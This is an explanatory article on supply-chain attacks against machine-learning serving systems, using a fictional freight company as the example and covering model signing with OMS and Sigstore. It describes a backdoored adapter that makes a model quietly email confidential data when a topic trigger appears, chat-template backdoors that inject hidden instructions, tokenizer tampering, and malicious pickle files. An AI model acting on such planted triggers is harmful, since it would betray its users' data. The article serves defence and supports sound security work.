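# Fake model updates and unauthenticated internal calls in machine-learning serving systems

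## How a model is served and what the parts trust

A machine-learning serving system is software that stores a trained model, loads it into memory and uses it to answer requests. The model arrives as a set of files called the model artefact, which includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration, a tokenizer that cuts text into units, and a chat template that arranges a conversation into the model's input format. Some artefacts also include adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a larger model's behaviour. A chain of programs downloads and loads these files and passes requests along, usually on many machines and often across several organisations.

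Attackers can abuse this chain in two ways. In model version spoofing, they get a system or its users to accept a different, altered or outdated model as a given version. In a forged internal call, they send commands while posing as one of the system's own components. Both attacks succeed when one part of the system accepts something from another without checking it.

### From the training team to an answer

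Tarnside Freight is a fictional haulage company of eighty people. Its customers write to an assistant that can trace a shipment, quote a price and change a booking. Two engineers built the assistant's model from an open-weight model, one whose weights are published by its developer, in this case people Tarnside doesn't know. They downloaded it from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, and trained it further on old support conversations. Google's announcement of a library for signing models describes this division of labour as typical: one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it, and the result goes into an application, with hubs carrying the files between stages.

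The engineers upload their finished files to object storage, a service that keeps files under path names in containers called buckets. They also enter the model in a registry, the company's catalogue of models and versions, where "assistant, production" points to a bucket path ending in "current". That path is a mutable reference, meaning that its name stays the same while its contents can change. The engineers can therefore ship a new model without editing anything else, and so can anyone else who can write to the bucket.

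Tarnside serves models with KServe, an open-source platform that runs on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across a group of machines. Before each copy of the inference server starts, a KServe component called the storage initializer downloads the model to local disk. The inference server, which at Tarnside is vLLM, then loads the model from there. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that nothing verifies this download and that it happens after Kubernetes has admitted the workload.

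Each copy of the model also fetches the files again when it starts. With 140 GB of files, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, Kliukovkin measured roughly 40 minutes per start from object storage on his single test machine. Besides the delay, repeated fetching creates a security risk. Two copies that start on different days can fetch different bytes under the same name, and both will serve customers.

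The largest models do not fit on one machine. Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) gives DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B as examples. vLLM places successive layers on different machines, which pass intermediate results to one another. Tarnside's machines are modest, so its model needs two of them. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Security* page described all traffic between these machines as "insecure by default" and made the operator responsible for putting them on an isolated network.

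The gateway receives a customer's message, checks the login, limits the rate of requests and forwards the message to the task planner, which splits the request into steps. For "my crate is stuck in Rotterdam, can you put it on Friday's boat?", the planner calls the inference server to interpret the message, looks up the crate, sends the booking tool a command to make the change, and calls the inference server again to write the reply. The booking tool changes real bookings on the planner's command.

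Inference servers can also have a management interface, whose endpoints load, replace or remove models rather than answer prompts. Tarnside's engineers use theirs to change a model without waiting 40 minutes for a restart. Each row below marks a point where one part accepts data or commands from another.

| Receiving part | What it accepts | From |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Base weights, chat template, sometimes Python code | Model hub |
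| Registry and bucket | New files, or a new target for "current" | Anyone with write credentials |
| Storage initializer | Whatever bytes sit at the path | Bucket |
| Inference server | Model files on local disk | Storage initializer |
| Management interface | Orders to load or replace a model | Anyone who reaches the port, unless the server checks |
| Worker nodes | Intermediate results and instructions | Coordinating process, other workers |
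| Task planner | Customer requests | Gateway |
| Inference server | Prompts | Task planner |
| Booking tool | Orders to change a booking | Task planner |
| Customer | An answer, and a claim about which model wrote it | Tarnside |

### Digests, signatures and identities

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the digest, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. Comparing a model's digest with an expected value is useful only if that value can be trusted. If Tarnside keeps the expected digest in the same bucket as the model, whoever overwrites the model can overwrite the digest too.

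A digital signature ties the digest to a signer. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly those bytes. For a model, one signature covers the digests of all the files. The person checking the signature also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a document, signed by an authority that both sides already trust, stating that a given public key belongs to a given name.

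TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts traffic, detects any changes made in transit and uses certificates to let the client confirm the server's identity. In ordinary TLS, the client does not prove its own identity. Mutual TLS (mTLS) requires a certificate from both ends, so Tarnside's booking tool could confirm that the program placing an order holds the planner's key, provided that each running service has its own identity.

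A message authentication code does a similar job with a shared secret. In HMAC, the common form, the sender computes a short tag from the secret and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so if the planner, the gateway and six tools share a secret, a valid tag shows only that one of the eight sent the message.

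Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Tarnside's billing service should not be allowed to replace the model, even if it has a valid certificate. If a server checks certificates but not permissions, it will carry out any request from a caller with a valid certificate.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many model files contain instructions that are executed when the file is loaded. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. A small virtual machine reads the instructions in order and keeps a stack of partly built objects. Most instructions do routine work, such as adding an item to a list. Some import a function by name from a Python module on the machine, and others take a function and its arguments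 off the stack and call it. Legitimate models also use these import and call instructions, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. An attacker uses them to call a function that executes operating-system commands.

The documentation of Python's *pickle* module warns never to load data that comes from an untrusted source or could have been altered, and suggests using an HMAC to detect tampering. In Tarnside's case, the hostile code would run inside the inference server before the server had answered any requests. It would have that process's credentials, including the private key for mTLS if the process can read it. The attacker could then call other services as the real inference server.

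Use of pickle is declining, though it is hard to tell how fast. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found it in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age. Most new uploads evidently use other formats, but the two figures don't show how many of the old files have gone out of use.

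Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the main library for building such models, has by default let a pickle file call only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights when it is loaded. *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's notice of the switch, cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked a training cluster by planting code in checkpoints, the saved states of a model.

The restriction breaks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 15.4% held a model that the restricted loader rejects. Some library maintainers turn the restriction off to keep their models working. OSV's January 2026 advisory, *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), reports that a crafted file could corrupt memory even in restricted mode and possibly run code, a flaw fixed in version 2.10.0. Scanners that inspect a file before anyone loads it can raise false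 alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues.

Safetensors removes the instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file as a text header that lists the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. The format is now the default on the hub. An external audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Removing the weights file as a route for code is a large gain, but the format doesn't check whether the numbers are the right ones, so a file with altered or outdated weights loads normally.

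The rest of the artefact can still contain programs, such as the chat template, which runs on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the template in GGUF files, which store the template and weights together. The altered template added hidden instructions to the prompt when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 90% to 15%, with no measurable loss on ordinary prompts.

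Some models also ship with Python code beside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that new architectures often need this code. Hugging Face's transformers library runs it once the user sets an option named trust_remote_code. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 as running Python modules from a model repository at start-up without checking that option. Choosing safetensors and leaving the option off would not have protected a Tarnside engineer from those modules.

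### The right bytes and the right caller

Every row of the table concerns whether the bytes are the ones we meant to serve or whether the caller is who it claims to be. Digests and signatures help verify the bytes, and mTLS helps verify the caller. An HMAC can do either, depending on whether it covers a stored file or a request.

Suppose somebody steals a Tarnside engineer's password and overwrites the files under "current". The next storage initializer opens a TLS connection to the storage service, finds the certificate valid and downloads the forged model. TLS does not prevent this because it only protects data from being read or altered in transit, and the files were forged before the transfer began. Mutual TLS would not help either, since it only adds proof to the storage service that the initializer is genuine.

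Now suppose Tarnside signs its models, and the storage initializer rejects any file without a valid signature. The server starts with the right model. But anyone on the office network can use the management interface without logging in, and an hour later a program on a visitor's laptop uses it to load a different model. The signature check ran only once, on the original files. Those files still have a valid signature, but customers now get answers from a model that was never checked.

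If the booking tool accepts orders from any program that uses the planner's name, an attacker can move a customer's crate without changing the correct, signed model on the server. A genuine caller can also deliver the wrong bytes. For example, a deployment script with a valid certificate and every permission it needs will install last month's model if "current" points to it.

### The attackers

The weakest attacker to consider is an outsider who has no password or key but can reach a port on a component that the engineers meant to keep internal, perhaps because of a firewall mistake. Whether the attacker can exploit that access depends on whether the component checks its callers.

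An attacker who controls storage or a hub account can alter a model's files without sending any commands. Siddiq and colleagues describe several versions of this attacker. One uploads a doctored copy of a good model under a new name. Another hijacks a maintainer's account and alters a repository that people already rely on, which is harder to notice because the name and download count are real. Attackers can also tamper with a mirror or a local cache, and a poisoned cache keeps supplying the altered model even when the original repository is clean. Tarnside is vulnerable to this attacker at the hub that supplied its base model and at its own storage bucket.

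A compromised internal service is harder to guard against. An attacker who takes over Tarnside's shipment-lookup tool also gets its certificate and secrets, so authentication succeeds because the calls really do come from the tool. Authorization then limits the damage. The attacker can do much less if the tool may only answer lookups than if it may also place bookings and load models.

The last attacker is a provider that misreports what it runs. Tarnside might send its overflow traffic to an outside company that hosts the same open-weight base model. It would receive the model's text but not its files, so it could not compute a digest to check them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs with a different statistical distribution from those of the published Llama weights. This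 is evidence of a mismatch, but the cause could be deceit, compression to save money or a configuration error.

Zhou and colleagues survey 120 studies of hosted language models and sort the attackers into six classes. Two are supply-chain attackers and dishonest providers, and the rest work through prompts, fine-tuning data, injected content or timing. There is no separate class for a hijacked internal service or for an outsider who reaches a management port, partly because the survey leaves out general cloud security.

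An attacker who can rewrite the deployment specification is harder to defend against than any of these. Kliukovkin treats this attacker as out of scope in his proposal for checking downloads, because the specification would also contain the expected digest and the permitted signer.

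## How a false model reaches the server through storage and model hubs

An attacker can make Tarnside serve a false model without touching the inference server by changing the files at the path the storage initializer reads, or anywhere upstream of it. The download looks normal because the address is right and the files have the expected names.

### Write access to the bucket

In the simplest route, an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password to overwrite the files under "current". The credential of the script that uploads finished models would work just as well. Either way, the forged model goes live when a copy of the server next restarts.

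Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a credential. *Pickle in the Middle*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's Python library for Vertex AI, its cloud platform for training and serving models. When a user uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the library built a bucket name from the user's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud and project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name and create the bucket first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it before uploading the victim's model to it.

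The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model file before a Google service read it. In Unit 42's test, an automatic function replaced the file 1.4 seconds after the upload. The replacement was a pickle file, so its code ran when the victim deployed the model. That code sent the researchers a credential for the Google-managed project that hosted the deployment, which let them read models from other deployments in the same project.

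The attack worked only if the default bucket for that region did not exist yet. Google added a random suffix to the bucket's name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April. In February, it had patched another flaw involving predictable bucket names, CVE-2026-2473, in a different part of Vertex AI, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### Pointing a name at different files

Tarnside's "current" path is a mutable reference, a name whose target can be changed. So are a "latest" tag, the main branch of a hub repository and a registry entry such as "assistant, production". An attacker who can change the target doesn't need permission to alter any existing file. At Tarnside, anyone who can edit the registry entry can point it at another bucket path. The initializer will then download whatever is there, while an engineer who inspects the original files will find them intact. The attacker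 may not have to forge a model, since they can point the name at an old one with known faults.

On a public hub, strangers can do this too. According to Unit 42's work on hub names, a program that asks Hugging Face's library for a model by author and name alone gets the latest version. The repository's maintainer, or anyone who steals the maintainer's password, can therefore change what the program runs. Red Hat warn that when a server pulls files from the hub at start-up, a change to the remote repository goes live without the operator deploying anything. Tarnside's deployment log would therefore not show the change to its model. Unit 42 recommend naming an exact commit, which is one recorded state of a repository, and Red Hat recommend naming a digest.

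### Registering a deleted account's name

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, anyone can then register the account name. In September 2025, Unit 42 showed how an attacker could exploit this and called the technique model namespace reuse. The attacker needs a hub account under the old name and a model name that software still requests.

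If a model's author deletes their account, downloads fail until an attacker recreates the model, and users may notice the outage. The takeover is harder to spot if the model was first transferred to another account. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account, and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old model names to the new ones, so existing code keeps working. If an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under one of the old model names, requests for that model go to the attacker's files instead, without any interruption.

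Unit 42 looked for abandoned Hugging Face author names in the catalogues of large cloud platforms. Vertex AI let customers deploy Hugging Face models directly and put a green check mark on those Google had verified as deployable. Several of these models were listed under author accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, code that makes the victim's machine connect to the attacker and accept commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to its container, which had limited scope inside Google Cloud.

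The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. They also found vulnerable models in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, but describe no takeover there. On GitHub, thousands of open-source projects referred to names that an attacker could claim, sometimes only in a default setting or a comment.

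Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects customers who deploy through the catalogue, but not programs that fetch models directly from the hub, and Unit 42 say the risk still exists. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) had already listed registering abandoned names, under the label "AI Jacking", among the ways an attacker could inherit a respected organisation's reputation.

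### An update from a trusted bot

Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch models from pickle to the safer safetensors format, but the service also opened a route for false models. A user entered the name of any public repository, including somebody else's, and an official account called SFconvertbot opened a pull request there, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. Owners widely accepted these proposals because they came from Hugging Face.

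To convert a pickle file, the service first had to load it, and loading it could run code. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the security company HiddenLayer in February 2024, describes an attack based on this. The researchers hid an instruction in a PyTorch model and submitted the model to the live service. The service ran the instruction and sent a web request to an address the researchers controlled, which showed that code inside the service could reach the internet. According to the service's source code, the bot's access token was available in the same environment, so an attacker could have copied it and proposed changes to any repository on the hub in the bot's name.

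The researchers say they did not take the token. They tested a further step only in their own imitation of the service, where injected code kept working after a page refresh. On the real service, that would have let an attacker alter every model that later users converted.

SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Google had accepted its proposed change to an image model that had been downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign that this model had been compromised, but owners had little chance of spotting a compromise by eye, because weights files consist of numbers that only a program can compare. Anyone who downloaded an altered model would have received it from the genuine repository, with the genuine maintainer's approval.

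HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. The report does not record what Hugging Face then changed. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security review of the safetensors library, had identified this weakness eleven months earlier, listing the library's PyTorch conversion utility as open to arbitrary code execution.

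### A malicious adapter on a genuine base model

Tarnside could verify every file of its base model and still serve an altered model if it also loads an adapter. The adapter is a separate file that the inference server combines with the base weights in memory, so the base model's digest stays correct. An attacker only needs to control where the adapter comes from, such as a hub repository, a bucket or a container image.

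In September 2026 Red Hat reproduced an attack of this kind that originsec had first demonstrated. It used an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with about half a billion parameters. The adapter was a 35 MB safetensors file with 8.8 million parameters, and training it took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The training set had 270 examples. In 130 of them, the user mentioned confidential drug research, and the example trained the model to email the data to an outside address before replying normally. The other 140 trained normal behaviour and included 45 legitimate emails to colleagues, so that the email tool would keep working as users expected. Because the trigger was a subject rather than a fixed phrase, a defender has no particular string to search for.

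Red Hat ran four prompts with and without the adapter. The base model behaved properly on all four. With the adapter loaded, it sent out the data on both prompts that contained confidential research, using a stand-in email tool that wrote to a local file. It handled the other two prompts, a public question and an email to a colleague, normally. The test shows that the attack can work on a small model, but not how reliably it would work or whether the same training would stay hidden in a much larger model after proper testing.

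### Code that runs and behaviour that changes

Unit 42's replacement models contained code, but Red Hat's adapter does not. Which defences can work depends on this difference. Code gives the attacker control of the machine and whatever credentials the inference server holds. A change in the model's behaviour gives the attacker influence over its answers and over any tool that acts on them.

Pickle files run their code while the server loads them, but other model files can run code later. Zhao and colleagues classed the GGUF format as safe from code injection, based on what was known in 2024. In 2026 Stuart Beck, a security researcher, found that the chat template in a GGUF file could run code through SGLang, an inference server similar to vLLM. Chat templates are written in a small language called Jinja2 and can reach ordinary Python functions unless the program processes them in a restricted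 mode. SGLang used the unrestricted mode in its reranking feature, which sorts documents by relevance to a query.

In the attack that The Hacker News (2026) describes, the victim downloads a GGUF file with a hostile template and loads it in SGLang. A phrase in the template directs SGLang to the vulnerable part of its program. The template's hostile code runs only when a request reaches the reranking endpoint, so a defender who tested the file only by loading it in isolation would see nothing wrong.

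The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns in its advisory *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* that an attacker could take over the host and move on to other systems. Cullen, who wrote the advisory, recommended the restricted mode and had received no reply or patch from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

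A template can also do harm without escaping into Python. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested only added text to the prompt, yet they ruined the model's accuracy. An attacker can also alter the tokenizer. A language model produces a series of numbers, and a file called tokenizer.json maps each number to text. ControlPlane explain that an attacker who edits this file controls the output without changing the weights, and they credit HiddenLayer with three demonstrations, each of which required changing a single string. If Tarnside's file mapped the number for "Friday" to "Monday", the booking tool would receive the wrong day even though the model had chosen the right one.

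### What scanners miss

Most scanners for model files flag any file that refers to a function on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade these scanners by using an unlisted function that does the same job, or by packing the file in a way that the scanner can't open but the loading library can. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested four such scanners on 29 published variants of these tricks, and none caught all 29.

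Their own tool, ModelShield, runs the model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. ModelShield flagged all 29 variants. The table gives the results on a test set published by Kellas and colleagues, and on 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

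| Tool | Malicious files flagged, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Malicious hub models flagged, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column is weak evidence of its accuracy, because ModelShield found those 41 models in the first place. The other scanners' scores in that column are more informative. PickleScan caught nearly all the malicious files in the older test set but only slightly more than half of the models from the hub.

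As the first column shows, ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files because it waits for harmful behaviour. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, for example by printing a message, and others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case acknowledge that a real attacker could exploit the same gap with code that waits for a certain date or input, and they recommend using both kinds of scanner.

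Using both produces many false alarms. On a sample of 10,000 models, the four scanners raised 565 alarms between them, and manual review confirmed 8. ModelShield caught 5 of those 8.

None of these methods suits an attack like Red Hat's. The adapter is a valid safetensors file, so it has no dangerous functions to list, and loading it causes no suspicious activity in the operating system. The stolen data leaves later, through an email tool that the operator deliberately gave the model. Red Hat suggests testing adapters before release with confidential-looking prompts and with prompts that should not trigger tool use. These tests can work, but testers have to guess the subject that sets off the behaviour.

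### Attacks on record

Zhao and colleagues made the first large count of malicious models on Hugging Face. They examined all 705,991 models they could access on 12 July 2024 through a mirror of the hub inside the Chinese financial company Ant Group. Their tool extracted suspicious code from the model files without running it, then applied taint analysis, which traces whether data from a sensitive source, such as the machine's stored settings, ends up somewhere dangerous, such as a network connection. They also added rules for known malicious patterns and reviewed the results by hand.

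They found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Pickle or a related format was used in 76, and the other 15 used a feature of the Keras library that can hold code. The total includes harmless proofs of concept by other researchers, and intent was not always clear. One account had published ten models that opened reverse shells to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, although they were labelled "for research use".

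Ali and Case found their 41 among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, about one in 2,600. They found none among the 30,000 ModelScope models and 10,000 Kaggle models in the same scan. The higher rate on Hugging Face than in Zhao and colleagues' study does not establish that attacks have become more common, because Zhao and colleagues used a different tool and counted old and new models together, while Ali and Case looked only at recent uploads. By 19 August, continued scanning of Hugging Face had found 105 more.

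Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware. One posed as a Qwen2 model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10 KB and opened a reverse shell. It stayed up for three days without the hub's scanners detecting it and was downloaded 108 times. Another posed as a LoRA adapter, collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers. Unlike Red Hat's adapter, it attacked through code. A third posed as a MiniLM model and was downloaded 126 times within an hour. The fourth posed as a Llama model and searched the user's command history for credentials.

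HiddenLayer also found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads in a day. NHI Mgmt Group describe the malware as a Windows infostealer that collected data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH, a tool for logging in to remote machines. They also mention artificial engagement with the repository, so the download count may greatly overstate the number of victims.

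In each of these hub cases, the attacker published a new repository containing code and relied on people to download it. The evidence for the more elaborate routes comes from researchers' tests. Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the Vertex AI library flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads*. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) includes a 20 April rating from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that puts exploitation of the SGLang flaw at the proof-of-concept stage. HiddenLayer raised the possibility that someone had compromised the conversion service before it did, but had no evidence of this.

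The lack of known cases is weakest as evidence of absence for attacks that change only a model's behaviour. Both counts came from tools that detect code or its effects, so a backdoored adapter could have been on the hub throughout without being included in either count.

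## How model signing works

A signature check detects whether a file differs from the one its publisher signed. This is easier than scanning for attacks, because a scanner can only stop those it recognises. The check catches altered weights, a rewritten chat template and hidden code equally well, as long as the verifier knows whose signature to expect.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that works on open-source software security. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues write in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format suits models of any type and size. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

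### From three files to one signature

Suppose Tarnside's engineers have finished a model consisting of three files: the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the signing tool creates a signature file from them.

1. The tool computes a digest of each file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
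3. It places the manifest in an in-toto statement. The in-toto project is an open framework for making claims about software, and its statement format attaches a claim to the digests of the files concerned.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in a wrapper called a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The signature also covers a label for the type of content, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different kind of document.
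5. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle. This file also contains the verification material, meaning the public key, certificates or log entries that help a verifier check the signature.

Signing the whole list protects a model better than signing each file separately. Red Hat point out that separate signatures let people mix signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could pair the weights of one Tarnside model with the tokenizer of another, and both signatures would be valid. Under OMS, the combination fails verification because no signed list contains both digests.

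A list of digests also saves time on large models. The tool can compute the digests in parallel and split very large files into pieces, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. If a repository offers the same weights in two formats, a verifier can check just the format it will load. Hashing takes long enough at this scale that *Sentry* (2025), which applies Sigstore-style signatures to models and datasets, focuses on that step.

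The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on deployments that signed some files, such as the weights, but left out templates and metadata, which an attacker could change without invalidating any signature. Signing every file and verifying the signatures when the model runs would have prevented the attack. The paper calls complete signing rare on open model hubs but gives no figure.

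### When one file changes

An attacker who can write to Tarnside's bucket swaps "Friday" for "Monday" in tokenizer.json. An engineer then downloads the model and runs the verification command. The table compares the digests, which are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 4be1…07 | 4be1…07 |
| config.json | a93c…5d | a93c…5d |
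| tokenizer.json | 71f0…c2 | e85b…19 |

The command first checks the signature on the manifest. This check passes because nobody has touched the signature file. It then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the manifest. The tokenizer's digest doesn't match, so verification fails.

The attacker might respond by writing the new digest into the manifest. All three digests would then match, but the signature check would fail because the signed statement has changed. The attacker would need Tarnside's private key to produce a valid signature for the changed statement.

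In a similar test, Red Hat signed a model from IBM's Granite family, confirmed that it verified, deleted config.json and ran verification again. This time it failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The wording is a little misleading, because the signature was still intact. The files on disk no longer matched the manifest.

An added file can also make verification fail. IBM's *Signature verification*, its instructions for checking Granite models, tells users to make sure their copy has no added, missing or modified files. IBM's command skips the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps its records. Verification does not protect skipped paths, so it makes sense to skip as few as possible.

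This kind of check would also have helped against the attack on Hugging Face's conversion bot that HiddenLayer described. If a maintainer had accepted altered weights from the bot, the publisher's earlier signature would no longer have matched the repository. But a genuine conversion causes the same mismatch, so the publisher has to sign again after every legitimate change and could easily sign altered weights without realising it.

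A publisher's signature does not cover changes that users make to a model. For example, many people run a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature covers the original weights and not the copy.

### Three ways to hold the key

The simplest arrangement is a bare key pair. The public key doesn't identify its owner, so each verifier must get it through a channel they already trust. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the OMS tool, also covers hardware devices that hold the private key, which make the key much harder to copy.

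With a certificate chain, a verifier needs only the certificate authority's root certificate and the name to expect, so Tarnside can change its key without contacting every verifier. A self-signed certificate lacks this advantage because Tarnside would be vouching for itself. Red Hat note that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

Engineers who sign models with a long-lived private key have to guard it for months or years. Keyless signing removes that burden by using, despite its name, a key that exists only for as long as it takes to sign. The system comes from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that runs free public signing services.

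Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the process. The engineer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a signed token confirming the login. The signing tool generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate that binds the public key to the engineer's identity, and records the certificate in a public log. The tool signs the model's manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a separate public log, which returns a timestamp. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key exists only in memory.

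People can verify the model long after the certificate has expired by using Rekor's timestamp to check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Both logs are append-only, and independent monitors watch them for deleted or altered entries.

An automated training job can sign a model without an engineer logging in. On GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts from a code repository, the signer's identity is the address and branch of the script's workflow file. Whether an engineer or a job signs, anyone can see who signed and when in the public log. A company can run its own copy of Sigstore to keep this information private.

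| Method | What the verifier needs in advance | What a thief needs | What could reveal the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The public key | The private key | A forged model turning up |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate and the expected name | The private key | A forged model turning up |
| Keyless | Sigstore's root keys, the expected identity and its issuer | The signer's account, or control of the signing workflow | An unexpected entry in the public log |

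### Knowing whose signature to expect

Suppose the attacker who edited Tarnside's tokenizer writes a new manifest and signs it through Sigstore with their own Google account. The digests match, the signature is valid, Fulcio's certificate is genuine, and Rekor has a record of the signing. Tarnside will accept the manifest if it accepts valid signatures from anyone.

According to Sigstore's guide for end users, verifiers should therefore decide beforehand which Sigstore instance they trust, which identity provider the signer should have used, and which identity they expect at that provider. The instance matters because anyone can set one up, and a careless operator might issue certificates without checking tokens properly. Naming the provider, also called the issuer, excludes certificates based on a login with any other provider. But checking only the provider is not enough, since anyone can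 open a GitHub account.

Bare keys carry the same risk. The bundle can contain the signer's public key, so a verifier who takes the key from the bundle instead of their own records will accept a bundle signed by anyone. Red Hat's documentation says that verification, unlike signing, has no sensible defaults. Sigstore's Go library has an option, with "Unsafe" in its name, that skips the identity check.

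Verifiers can also define the expected identity too loosely. Some tools accept a pattern, such as any workflow in any of a company's repositories. That's convenient, but anyone who can add a workflow to one of those repositories could then sign a production model. PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, supports Sigstore-based attestations. Its *Security model* warns that even with an exact identity, publishers need to limit who can trigger the workflow.

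The verifier needs to know which identity to expect, so Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to post it where users can find it easily and only trusted people can change it. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table with the release manager's email address and issuer for each signed release of Python. Sigstore also suggests the project's README, but this is a poor choice for a model if the README is in the same repository as the weights, because someone who hijacks the repository can replace the model, its signature and the identity together.

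IBM publishes the signing identity and issuer for its Granite models in its own documentation. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download NVIDIA's public certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC's servers could therefore replace both the certificate and the models. Customers would be safer obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through a separate channel and keeping it.

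Tarnside doesn't know the people who published its base model, so a name on a certificate gives its engineers little reason to trust the publishers. The engineers can still record the identity that signed the first version and require the same one for later versions. That would help against the re-registered account names that Unit 42 found, because a stranger can take over a deleted hub name without gaining access to the old author's company login.

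Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that even a signature with the expected identity shows only that someone logged in with that identity and signed at a particular time. It doesn't show that the login was legitimate, that the person should have signed, or that the software is any good. The maker of Red Hat's data-stealing adapter, for example, could have given it a valid signature.

### Stolen keys and stolen accounts

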